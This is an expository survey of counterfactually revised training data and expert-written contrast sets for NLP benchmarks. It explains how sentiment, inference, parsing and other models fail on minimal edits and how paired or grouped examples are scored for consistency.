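Kaushik and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They left out the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, at 65 cents a revision. They had three instructions:

1. The revised text must be coherent.
2. The new label must describe it accurately.
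3. Nothing may change unnecessarily.

Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly spam or reviews whose sentiment had not changed. For 60 reviews neither revision was acceptable, which left 2,440. For each of these they kept one acceptable revision, chosen at random. They used 1,707 of the pairs of originals and revisions for training, 245 for tuning the models and 488 for testing.

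Inference pairs took more work, because there are two sentences to edit and two other labels to aim for. Some workers revised the hypothesis and left the premise alone, while others did the reverse. Each original pair therefore needed four revisions, as in this invented example:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A boy is kicking a ball in a park | A boy is outdoors | Entailment |
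| Revised hypothesis | A boy is kicking a ball in a park | A boy is outdoors with his brother | Neutral |
| Revised hypothesis | A boy is kicking a ball in a park | A boy is indoors | Contradiction |
| Revised premise | A boy is kicking a ball | A boy is outdoors | Neutral |
| Revised premise | A boy is kicking a ball in a gym | A boy is outdoors | Contradiction |

Three more workers checked the label of every revised pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements among them. The researchers kept an original only if all four of its revisions were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The final training set has 6,664 revised pairs and the test set has 1,600.

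### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues catalogued eight common ways of turning a review around. Four of them are:

| Kind of revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a fact into a hope | is fantastic | is supposed to be fantastic |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | a "deep" and "realistic" (who are they kidding?) view |
| Replacing a modifier | highly fascinating | highly expected |
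| Changing the rating | 3 stars out of 10 | 8 stars out of 10 |

The sarcasm example comes from a review in which the editor also put scare quotes around "thriller-drama" but kept the words. A film's genre does not affect whether the review is positive, so editors had no reason to change it.

Two editors of the same review often changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions that both editors changed by the number that at least one of them changed. The overlap averaged 25.5%, and was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for those of more than 300. A long review contains many expressions of opinion, so its sentiment can be reversed in many ways. Any single revision therefore shows one set of changes that is enough to reverse the sentiment, and some of the words it leaves unchanged are also relevant.

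### Results on film reviews

The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on the original test reviews and on their revisions. Guessing would score 50%. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads text in both directions and, unlike BERT, had no pretraining.

| Training reviews | SVM: original / revised | Bi-LSTM: original / revised | BERT: original / revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
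| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. The SVM trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews but 58.3% on originals. BERT's accuracy fell much less in both directions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text was varied enough that many of the spurious patterns did not hold in it.

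Adding more original reviews helped only a little. With 19,000 originals, all three classifiers still did worse on revised reviews than with a combined set of 3,400 original and revised reviews. A naive Bayes classifier, which also works from word counts, fell from 47.3% to 42.8% on revised reviews when its training set grew from 1,700 to 19,000 originals. On original reviews, the SVM and BERT scored less than two points lower with the combined set than with 3,400 originals, and the Bi-LSTM scored a point higher.

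The SVM's accuracy may have collapsed for more than one reason. A revised review keeps most of the original's words, and a classifier that adds up word weights can easily miss a few changes among hundreds of words, whether or not it relies on genre. Word counts can still be enough to classify revisions, since the same kind of classifier reached 91.2% on them after training on revisions. It reached only 80.0% on originals after training on the same number of originals, possibly because editors used a narrower vocabulary than reviewers. The words editors added most often when making a review positive included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

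### Why "horror" stops predicting the label

Suppose that 100 of the original reviews contain the word "horror", and that 65 of them are negative and 35 positive. A classifier trained on these reviews learns that the word predicts a negative review. Editors then reverse the sentiment of every review but keep the word. The 65 negative reviews become positive and the 35 positive ones negative, so in the revisions alone "horror" predicts a positive review. Learning some cues backwards in this way is one reason why classifiers trained only on revisions fail on originals.

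In the combined set, the word occurs in 65 + 35 = 100 negative reviews and 35 + 65 = 100 positive ones. The same holds for any word that the editors never touch. If it starts out in n₊ positive and n₋ negative reviews, it ends up in n₊ + n₋ of each, and

P(positive | word) = (n₊ + n₋) / 2(n₊ + n₋) = ½.

A word such as "tedious" remains evidence of a negative review, because editors remove such words when making a negative review positive and add them when making a positive review negative. As expected, Kaushik and colleagues found genre words among the SVM's highest-weighted features when it was trained on only the originals or only the revisions, but not when it was trained on both.

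They also cut the passages that editors had changed from the original reviews and trained classifiers on what remained. The SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM still scored 58% to 60% on complete reviews, so the unedited text helps predict the label. Some of that signal may be genuine opinion that the editor didn't need to change, given how little two editors agreed. BERT scored 49.2% on this test, no better than guessing.

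The cancellation works for single words, but a network that responds to combinations of words could in principle still find some that predict the label. In the first version of their abstract, from September 2019, Kaushik and colleagues called models trained on the combined data "insensitive" to cues like genre. They changed this to "less sensitive" in the revised version of February 2020.

### Results on inference pairs

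BERT was much less robust on inference than on film reviews. Guessing here would score about a third.

| BERT's training pairs | Originals | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Originals and all revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
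| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

A model that relies on the hypothesis does badly on revised premises. If it is given only the hypothesis, its accuracy on revised premises follows from its accuracy on the originals. It gives the same answer for an original pair and the two versions with revised premises. Those three pairs all have different labels, so it gets exactly one right. If its accuracy on the originals is a, its accuracy on the revised premises must be (1 − a)/2. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on the hypotheses of 500,000 original pairs. It scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% on the revised premises, where the formula predicts 15.5%.

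By the same formula, a model that ignored premises and still scored 72.2% on originals would get about 14% on revised premises. BERT got 39.7%, so it used the premise to some extent, but often still predicted the label suggested by the hypothesis alone.

Revised hypotheses are a weaker test. The Bi-LSTM trained on hypotheses alone scored 53.2% on them, far above the 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. SNLI's workers had originally written new hypotheses for given premises too, and the editors seem to have picked up similar habits. "No" was among the words they added most often when aiming for a contradiction, but not for either of the other labels. Such habits would also explain why training on revised hypotheses left BERT's accuracy on originals almost unchanged, while training on revised premises lowered it by more than 20 points.

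BERT trained on originals and revisions together scored 64.6% on revised premises, 20 points more than when trained on the same number of originals and 10 points more than when trained on 500,000 originals. It lost about four points on original pairs. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 44.0% on original pairs after training on the combined set, compared with 60.2% after training on 8,300 originals, since many hypotheses in the combined set came with three different labels.

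Researchers have continued to use the revised pairs as test material. *DecodingTrust* (2023) placed the revised version of a test pair in the prompt as a worked example, to test whether it would mislead OpenAI's models. The example made GPT-3.5 more accurate and hardly affected GPT-4. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends the revisions to other languages and uses them as out-of-distribution data.

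### Can a model recognise a revised text?

If revised reviews have a recognisable style, a model trained on both original and revised reviews could learn a separate rule for each. It could treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review in originals and of a positive one in revisions. It would then do well on both test sets while still relying on the shortcut.

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell originals from revisions. On film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, BERT scored 77.3% and the SVM 67.4%. On inference pairs, BERT scored 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses. Two thirds of those pairs were revisions, so always answering "revised" would have scored 66.7%. BERT had therefore learned almost nothing that distinguished revised pairs from originals.

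The editors of film reviews therefore left traces that BERT can detect when trained to, but this doesn't show that BERT uses them when classifying sentiment. This is of little concern for the SVM, which gives each word a single weight regardless of the rest of the review. It cannot treat "horror" differently in different reviews, so the drop in the weight of genre words is a real change in its rule. BERT can combine cues, and its 95.1% accuracy on revised reviews doesn't show whether it did.

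The traces also weaken the revised reviews as a test, because one pool of workers wrote both the training and the test revisions.

### Reviews of other things

Testing on unedited text from other sources avoids that problem. In the ICLR 2020 version of their paper, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews of local businesses. They compared classifiers trained on 1,700 original reviews plus 1,700 revisions with classifiers trained on 3,400 originals, so that the number of training texts could not explain any advantage.

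Nearly every model was more accurate on all three sources after training on the combined set. The exception was a classifier built on ELMo, an earlier pretrained language model, which did better on Amazon reviews after training on the originals alone.

These results are better evidence than the scores on revised reviews that the training changed something useful, but they don't identify the cause. One possible explanation is that the classifier relies less on words like "horror", which are rare in reviews of kitchen appliances, and therefore more on general words of praise and blame, which carry over to other products. But editors also added many such general words, so the combined set may have taught them more directly, and removing film-specific cues may have contributed little. Comparing these results with those of a classifier trained on ordinary reviews rich in the same opinion words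 would help separate the two explanations.

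## 2020: experts write contrast sets for ten benchmarks

Gardner and colleagues had researchers write edits for testing only, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers write them for both training and testing. The Gardner paper, which also circulates under the title *Evaluating NLP Models via Contrast Sets* (2020), has 26 authors and covers ten benchmarks, all in English. For most of the benchmarks, the people who built the test set also edited it.

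### What counts as a small edit

By definition, the examples in a contrast set lie within a small distance ε of the original example. Gardner and colleagues let experts in the task decide how to measure that distance and how to sample the examples.

How much the experts changed in a "small" edit varied a lot. In PERSPECTRUM, where a model decides whether an argument is for or against a claim, changing one word turns "Should uniforms be worn at school" into "Should uniforms be banned at school". Reversing the sentiment of an IMDb review took changes in several sentences. In NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, an editor could replace a whole photograph with one that showed a different number of dogs. These edits all count as small because an expert judged that one aspect of the example had changed and the rest had stayed close. Counting changed words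 or pixels would not put them on one scale.

Most of the edits change the gold label, but some don't. In MATRES, for example, the task is to decide which of two events in a news article happened first. One original sentence is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." An editor moved the clause with "once" to the front, which changes the order in which the events are mentioned but not the order in which they happened. Another edit replaced "once" with "before", which changes the answer. A model that assumes events happened in the order they are mentioned will get at least one of these versions wrong.

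### Who writes the edits, and when

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts first list the phenomena they want the benchmark to cover, then draw examples from the test set and edit each one using the list as a guide. On most of the benchmarks, 1,000 edits took about a week of one person's work.

They preferred dataset authors to crowdworkers because the authors know best what their dataset should test, which is hard to convey to someone outside the field. The drawback is that very few people write each set. One person wrote all 150 parsing edits, and one wrote all 339 edited questions for BoolQ. A model that never trains on the edits can't learn the writer's habits, but the writer may still have overlooked whole kinds of edits.

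The experts wrote the contrast sets by hand because a program that changes an example's correct answer has to determine the new one, so it must already be able to do the task. In 2020 that ruled out most automatic methods, except for easy edits such as paraphrases. Language models have since weakened this argument. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Google's Gemini generated 3,000 edited SNLI pairs, and people checked only a tenth of them.

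Editors also worked without looking at any model's answers, except that Gardner and colleagues allowed them to try a model on the first few edits to see which phenomena were worth their time. Someone who watches a model while editing tends to collect that model's mistakes, which makes the resulting examples less informative about other models. Adversarial examples are deliberately built around a model's mistakes, and they leave the correct answer unchanged.

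Ideally, a contrast set is released with its dataset. A few years later, researchers have already designed models around the original test and drawn conclusions from it, and the people editing the examples know too much about how current models fail. All ten contrast sets from 2020 came out later than their datasets, nine years later in the case of IMDb. Gardner and colleagues considered a late contrast set better than none.

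### DROP, NLVR2 and dependency parsing

DROP is a reading test that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic. Its paragraphs come from Wikipedia and describe American football games, census results and wars. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions introduced several patterns. The most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. Many questions also need only one step of reasoning.

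The editors added reasoning steps, reversed part of a question's meaning (for example by changing "shortest" to "longest"), or changed the order of events. In one original passage, the Spanish regained Bahia in the spring of 1625 and fought off the English at Cadiz that autumn, and the question is which happened first. The editor changed the date of the Cadiz battle to the winter of the year before but left it second in the paragraph. The correct answer is now Cadiz, but a model that relies on the order of mention will still answer Bahia.

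For NLVR2, the editors changed either the sentence or one of the photographs. If the left photograph shows four dogs and the right shows two, the sentence that the left image contains twice as many dogs is true. Changing "twice" to "three times" makes it false, and so does replacing one photograph with another that shows a different number of dogs. Other edits changed "at least one" to "exactly one", dogs to cats, or the colour of a glass.

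In dependency parsing, a much older task, a program works out which word each word in a sentence attaches to. The editor chose a classic difficulty, deciding where a prepositional phrase attaches. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" attaches to "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to "spaghetti". Starting from real sentences, the editor kept the preposition and changed the words near it, so that "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency". Few sentences could be changed this way and still sound natural, and the editor had to mark the grammar of each new sentence again. The phrase attaches to a verb in half of the 150 original sentences and to a noun in the other half.

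Gardner and colleagues warn editors not to introduce new challenges, since a contrast set should test the original task more closely, not replace it with a harder one. Adding reasoning steps to DROP questions comes close to breaking this rule. They justify the additions on the grounds that questions about football already had such steps, and the editors extended the pattern to questions about censuses and wars.

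### Lower scores on all ten

For each benchmark, Gardner and colleagues took a model that was at or near the best of its time, trained it on the original training set, and compared its scores on the original test set and on the edits. Five of the ten results are:

| Benchmark | Model | Metric | Original test | Edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN (built on BERT) | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 |
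| NLVR2 | LXMERT | Accuracy | 76.4 | 61.1 |
| IMDb | BERT | Accuracy | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | RoBERTa | Accuracy | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| English parsing | Biaffine parser with ELMo | Correct attachments, among those the edit changed | 64.7 | 46.0 |

F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the gold answer. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer, with recall R, the share of the gold answer's words that the model gave: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). On the other five benchmarks, scores fell by 9.9 to 24.0 points.

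The table doesn't show whether DROP has worse artifacts than IMDb, because the metrics, models and set sizes differ. The editors also chose different kinds of edits for each task, and a team that picks harder phenomena will get a larger drop in score. In some cases the two columns are based on different examples. The BoolQ edits, for instance, come from 70 originals, while the score for comparison covers the original test set.

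The parsing result is easier to interpret, because both scores come from the same 150 sentences. The parser attached the phrase correctly in both versions of only 17.3% of the pairs, and in exactly one version of (64.7 − 17.3) + (46.0 − 17.3) = 76.1%. Each sentence has two plausible attachments, so getting exactly one version right means that the parser gave the same answer twice and did not react to the edit. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it has a fixed preference for attaching "with" to, say, "demanded" rather than "talks", whatever comes next. A parser of the same design scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, but that standard test averages over every word in a sentence, which can easily hide a fault in one construction.

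### Recording the edit type

If the editors record what kind of change they made, a score can be broken down afterwards without anyone having to sort the errors by hand. Gardner and colleagues did this for 100 of the DROP edits:

| Edit type | Share of the 100 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reasoning steps | 38% | 67.5 |
| Reversing part of the meaning | 37% | 53.2 |
| Reordering events | 25% | 47.3 |

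The model did worst on reordered events, although these edits don't make a question longer or add a step. They do break the pattern that questions follow the order of the paragraph, so the model may have done worse because it relied on that pattern. However, the groups are small and start from different questions, and there are no separate scores for the original questions in each group. Questions about wars may have been harder for the model even before editing.

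The breakdown for MATRES is less informative. The model was right on 66.5% of edits to the order of mention and 60.0% of edits to words such as "before" and "once". There were only about 100 edits of the second kind, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

### Are the edited examples just harder?

A model might score lower on edited examples because they are harder or because some of the new labels are wrong. In either case, people would score lower too. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four benchmarks by answering at least 100 original examples and an edited version of each. Nobody answered examples they had edited themselves. Two of the four benchmarks, Quoref and ROPES, are not in the table of model scores above. Quoref questions require working out whom a pronoun or description refers to, and ROPES questions require applying a passage about causes and effects to a new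 situation.

| Benchmark | Metric | People: original / edited | Model: original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Accuracy | 94.3 / 93.9 | 93.8 / 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Accuracy | 91.5 / 90.3 | 90.3 / 85.7 |
| Quoref | F1 | 95.2 / 88.4 | 70.5 / 55.4 |
| ROPES | Exact match | 76.0 / 73.0 | 47.7 / 32.5 |

On IMDb, people lost 0.4 points on the contrast set and BERT lost 9.6, so added difficulty explains little of BERT's drop. It may explain more on Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's 15.1. Some Quoref edits add a step, such as asking for the name of a person's father instead of the person's own name, so a lower human score is not surprising.

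The check is limited because its subjects had helped write the paper, so they knew what a contrast set is and would have watched for small edits that change the answer. With about 100 examples per benchmark, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Nobody ran the check on NLVR2, parsing, or DROP, which had the largest decline.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of changing the answer from the effect of making a problem harder. Twelve PhD students edited each of 279 competition mathematics problems in two ways, keeping both edits as small as possible while changing the answer. The original method of solution still worked after the "simple" edit but not after the "hard" edit, which required a more difficult method. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple edits and 78.5% of the hard ones. Changing the answer alone did not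 lower its score, and the drop on the hard edits could be due entirely to the added difficulty.

Huang and colleagues read the wrong solutions to find the cause of the drop. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three speak in a fixed order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. From 20 errors per model, Huang and colleagues estimated that mistakes of this kind made up 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. These rough figures suggest that much of the drop came from ordinary difficulty and a substantial part from applying an old solution where it no longer fits.

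### Experts and crowdworkers edit the same reviews

For IMDb, Gardner and colleagues used the same reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had given to crowdworkers, with the same BERT setup and training data, to compare the experts' edits with the crowdworkers'. Their paper doesn't give the results side by side, so the comparison here combines scores from both papers. Their BERT scored 93.8% on the 488 original test reviews, close to the 93.2% that Kaushik and colleagues reported after training on 19,000 original reviews, so they probably used that training set. Its accuracy fell by 9.6 points on the experts' edits, while the earlier model's fell by 4.9 points, to 88.3%, on the crowdworkers' revisions.

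The experts' edits therefore seem to have been harder for BERT, though the two edited sets differ by only about 20 reviews. Crowdworkers had often added plain words of praise such as "great" and "amazing", which any sentiment classifier can recognize. The experts sometimes made less obvious changes. In one review, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end" became one who was "extremely amused" and "felt quite happy". But the experts' edits were not always consistent. Another edited review calls a film the most horrendous of 2002 and still ends by crediting it with real freedom of speech. Such lapses could also make a review harder to classify, though the human score of 93.9% suggests that they rarely kept readers from recognizing the sentiment.

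### What a correct answer leaves open

Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but not that it is right. The editors wrote an average of one to five edits per original out of countless possible ones, so a model that gets them all right may still fail on another.

Each of PERSPECTRUM's 217 originals has a single edit that negates the claim in some way, as when "Should we live in space?" becomes "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?" Since negation reverses the label, a model whose predictions stayed the same after the edit would be right only where it had been wrong before, or about 10% of the time. RoBERTa scores 85.7%, so its predictions do respond to these negations. It could still miss a change from "all schools" to "some schools", because no edit tests for that. Gardner and colleagues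 take the high scores on PERSPECTRUM and IMDb as a sign that models already handle the phenomena in those datasets fairly well, but the PERSPECTRUM results support this only for negated claims.

An ordinary test set has the same limit, since it also samples only a few points from a very large space. But the points in a contrast set lie where a model that relies on a shortcut is likely to go wrong.

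### Later sets for other tasks and languages

Shmidman, Guedalia and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Challenge Set for Hebrew Morphological Disambiguation and Diacritics Restoration*, noted that all ten benchmarks were in English and none dealt with the forms of words. Written Hebrew usually leaves out vowels, so one spelling can stand for several words. For example, the spelling of the plural "you" can also mean "with them", which is about ten times rarer. The best Hebrew parser of the time recognised "with them" in only 0.24% of the sentences where it was the right reading. This failure would barely lower the parser's score on an ordinary test, since always choosing "you" is right about 91% of the time.

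Shmidman and colleagues collected at least 400 sentences for each reading of 21 such spellings. They call the collections contrast sets, but the sentences are real rather than edits of one another. A wrong answer therefore shows which reading a parser misses but doesn't isolate the words that caused the error. Shmidman and colleagues also trained on their contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues had avoided.

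Chen and Palmer (2022), in *Contrast Sets for Stativity of English Verbs in Context*, followed the original method more closely. Their task is to decide whether a verb describes a state or something that happens. "Mary ran the Buenos Aires Marathon" is dynamic, and "Mary was a participant in the Buenos Aires Marathon" is stative. They wrote nearly 300 edits by hand and recorded the type of each. A classifier built on BERT was right on 79.5% of the originals and 52.7% of the edits, where always answering "stative" would have scored about 59%.

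Noisy labels are a more serious worry here than on IMDb. Trained annotators agree on only 79% to 82% of ordinary clauses. Three of them labeled each original, whereas each edited clause was given the opposite label of its original. Some of the new labels are debatable. Changing "blackjack has been a high-profile target" to "has functioned as a high-profile target" makes the clause dynamic according to Chen and Palmer, but many readers would still see a state. The result also varied by source, with a drop of 55 points on news and none on a journal article, which supplied only 19 originals.

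*Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties* (2022) describes a method in which people help generate and filter the edits. The resulting contrast sets made programs better at detecting grammatical features of Indian English and African American English.

### What dataset builders adopted

TORQUE, a reading test about the order of events, was an early benchmark to follow the recommendation to include contrast sets from the start. Two of its authors, Ning and Gardner, had also worked on the ten contrast sets. *TORQUE* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "He ate his breakfast and went out." A model asked what happened after he ate can answer "went" without understanding "after", because "went" is the only other event in the sentence. A second question therefore asks what happened before he ate, and the correct answer is that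 nothing in the text did.

Half of the 21,200 questions that writers contributed to TORQUE are edits of this kind. But crowdworkers wrote them, against the advice of Gardner and colleagues, and the edits are in the training data as well as the test data. Even after training on such edits, RoBERTa answered only 51.1% of the test questions exactly right, compared with 84.5% for one of the authors on a sample of 100. The model passed 34.5% of whole groups of related questions, and the author passed 82.5%.

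Label-changing edits are now common in mathematics and logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) has 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a new answer, and reports that models often still gave the stock solution. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes versions of olympiad problems that experts made unanswerable. The drops it lists, such as one model's fall from 100% to 10%, are for single problems picked as examples, so they don't show the typical drop.

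In other recent work, experts check edits more often than they write them. For *BrokenMath* (2025), an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist verified all 504 problems that the team had turned into false statements. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) lists later contrast sets that programs produced for sentiment, inference, reading comprehension and video captions. To make the 762 contrast sets of *ViRA* (2026), one model picked objects in photographs and another redrew them. *CompoSET* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, was released with its 1,776 single edits sorted into 16 types, as Gardner and colleagues had advised.

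These cases cover only some new datasets, but they suggest that dataset builders were more willing to use small edits as a test than to write them by hand.

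## How pairs and sets are scored

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of film reviews, each with a positive review and a version edited to be negative. A model that always answers "positive" has 50% accuracy on the 200 reviews, even though the edits never change its answer. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, the same model scores 0%.

Accuracy can also hide the difference between two better models. One model gets 50 pairs completely right and gives the same answer twice on the other 50. Another gets 75 pairs completely right and has both answers wrong on the other 25. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but the first changes its answer after only half of the edits, while the second changes its answer after every edit.

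### Winograd schemas

Researchers first ran into this problem with Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain that the organisers planned to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, is right on one sentence and wrong on the other, so its expected score is exactly 50%. People score around 95%.

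At the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019 a fine-tuned RoBERTa had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, with each sentence scored separately.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, had already tried a different kind of pair. They swapped the two candidates in 131 sentences, so that "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" became "Janie did not pass the ball to Emma", which also swaps the correct answer. The accuracy of an ensemble of 14 language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4% after the swap. Its answer changed in only 44.3% of the pairs, a figure they called its consistency. Consistency also counts pairs where both answers are wrong, since the answer changes in those too. If a and b are the two accuracies and c is the consistency, the share of pairs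 with both answers right is (a + b − 1 + c) / 2. For the ensemble, this is 30.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, scored the two halves of each schema together. People's scores fell less under this "pair accuracy" than most of the models' scores did. BERT often favoured the same noun in both halves. For example, after "Alice looked for her friend Jade in the crowd", it strongly preferred Alice both as the person who "always has good luck" and as the person who "always wears a red turban".

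*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended joint scoring to groups of any size by giving each group the score of its worst answer. They tested models on the original schemas and on WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar puzzles written by crowdworkers. The last two columns of the table follow from the first two and are not in their paper.

| Model and test | Single sentences right | Both halves right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
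|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned; original schemas | 89.7 | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned; WinoGrande | 71.5 | 58.5 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, not fine-tuned; WinoGrande | 58.7 | 20.8 | 75.7 | 3.5 |
| ALBERT-base, not fine-tuned; WinoGrande | 52.8 | 7.6 | 90.3 | 2.1 |

Any model that makes mistakes will score lower on pairs than on single sentences, so RoBERTa's drops of 10 and 13 points don't by themselves show that it ignored the changed word. If its mistakes fell on sentences at random, RoBERTa would get about 0.897² = 80% of the original pairs right and 0.715² = 51% of the WinoGrande pairs. Its actual scores are close to the first figure and above the second.

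The ALBERT results are much stronger evidence. Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and had the models choose between the two special words, such as "large" and "small". They describe the results as random, but ALBERT-base scored far below the 25% of pairs that guessing would get right, because it chose the same word for both nouns in nine pairs out of ten.

Many WinoGrande sentences have no partner, and these seem to be easier. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the full development set but 71.5% on the sentences with partners. Later results often count single sentences rather than pairs. For example, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4. Even if every sentence had a partner, a model with that score could have both sentences right in anywhere from 75% to 87.5% of pairs.

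Joint scoring removes the advantage of any cue outside the changed word, but the changed word can be a cue too. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" either "repaired" or "removed". People talk about repairing roofs and removing trees, so word associations are enough to solve both halves. RoBERTa still got 40% of the original pairs right when both nouns were deleted from the text. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that programs had beaten the challenge without acquiring reliable common sense.

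### Contrast consistency

Gardner and colleagues apply the same all-or-nothing rule to contrast sets. For N sets, where ŷᵢⱼ is the model's answer to example j of set i and yᵢⱼ is the gold label,

contrast consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[ŷᵢⱼ = yᵢⱼ].

The term 1[…] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake on any example in a set, including the original, makes the product for that set 0. In DROP, Quoref and ROPES, where answers can be partly right, Gardner and colleagues counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.8.

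When each original has one edit, the two accuracies limit what the consistency can be. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the limits for any two versions of a question. If a is the accuracy on originals and b the accuracy on edits,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ consistency ≤ min(a, b).

Consistency is lowest when the model's mistakes on originals and edits fall in different pairs, and highest when they overlap in as many pairs as possible. If the mistakes are unrelated, consistency is the product of the two accuracies, a × b. Some reviews or questions are hard in both versions, which pushes consistency above a × b. Repeating an answer after an edit that changes the label pushes consistency below a × b.

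The next table applies this to four of the ten benchmarks. The accuracies and reported consistencies come from Gardner and colleagues, and the other three columns are calculated from those accuracies. MC-TACO tests everyday knowledge of time, such as how long a storm lasts.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: original / edited | Lowest possible | If mistakes are unrelated | Highest possible | Reported consistency |
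|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8 / 84.2 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 / 85.7 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| English parsing | 64.7 / 46.0 | 10.7 | 29.8 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The reported figure for IMDb is slightly below the lowest possible value, so the three IMDb scores can't all be correct for the same 488 pairs. The original accuracy may come from a larger test set or another run, or one of the figures may be slightly wrong. The same uncertainty applies to other benchmarks where the original score includes examples that weren't edited.

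Even without this problem, we would learn little about BERT from its consistency on IMDb. If its mistakes on the two halves of a pair were unrelated, accuracies this high would leave both answers wrong in only 1% of pairs, and the reported consistency is about what you would expect from the two accuracies.

For parsing, where both accuracies come from the same sentences, consistency is well below the 29.8% expected if mistakes on the two versions were unrelated. Unrelated mistakes would also leave exactly one version right in 51% of pairs. The parser got exactly one right in 76% of pairs because it so often kept the same attachment after the edit.

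### Chance levels and the size of a set

If each example has k possible answers and a set has m examples, random guessing gets the whole set right with probability (1/k)ᵐ. With two possible answers, this is 25% for a pair, 12.5% for three examples and 6.3% for four. An SNLI example and the four revisions that Kaushik and colleagues collected for it make a set of five, with three possible labels each, so the chance level is 0.4%.

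Larger sets are also harder for good models. Adding an example to a set can never raise the score and usually lowers it. A model that is right on 90% of examples, and whose mistakes are independent, would have a consistency of 81% on pairs but 53% on sets of six. Consistency scores from benchmarks with different set sizes are therefore not comparable, and a team can lower every model's score by writing more edits per original.

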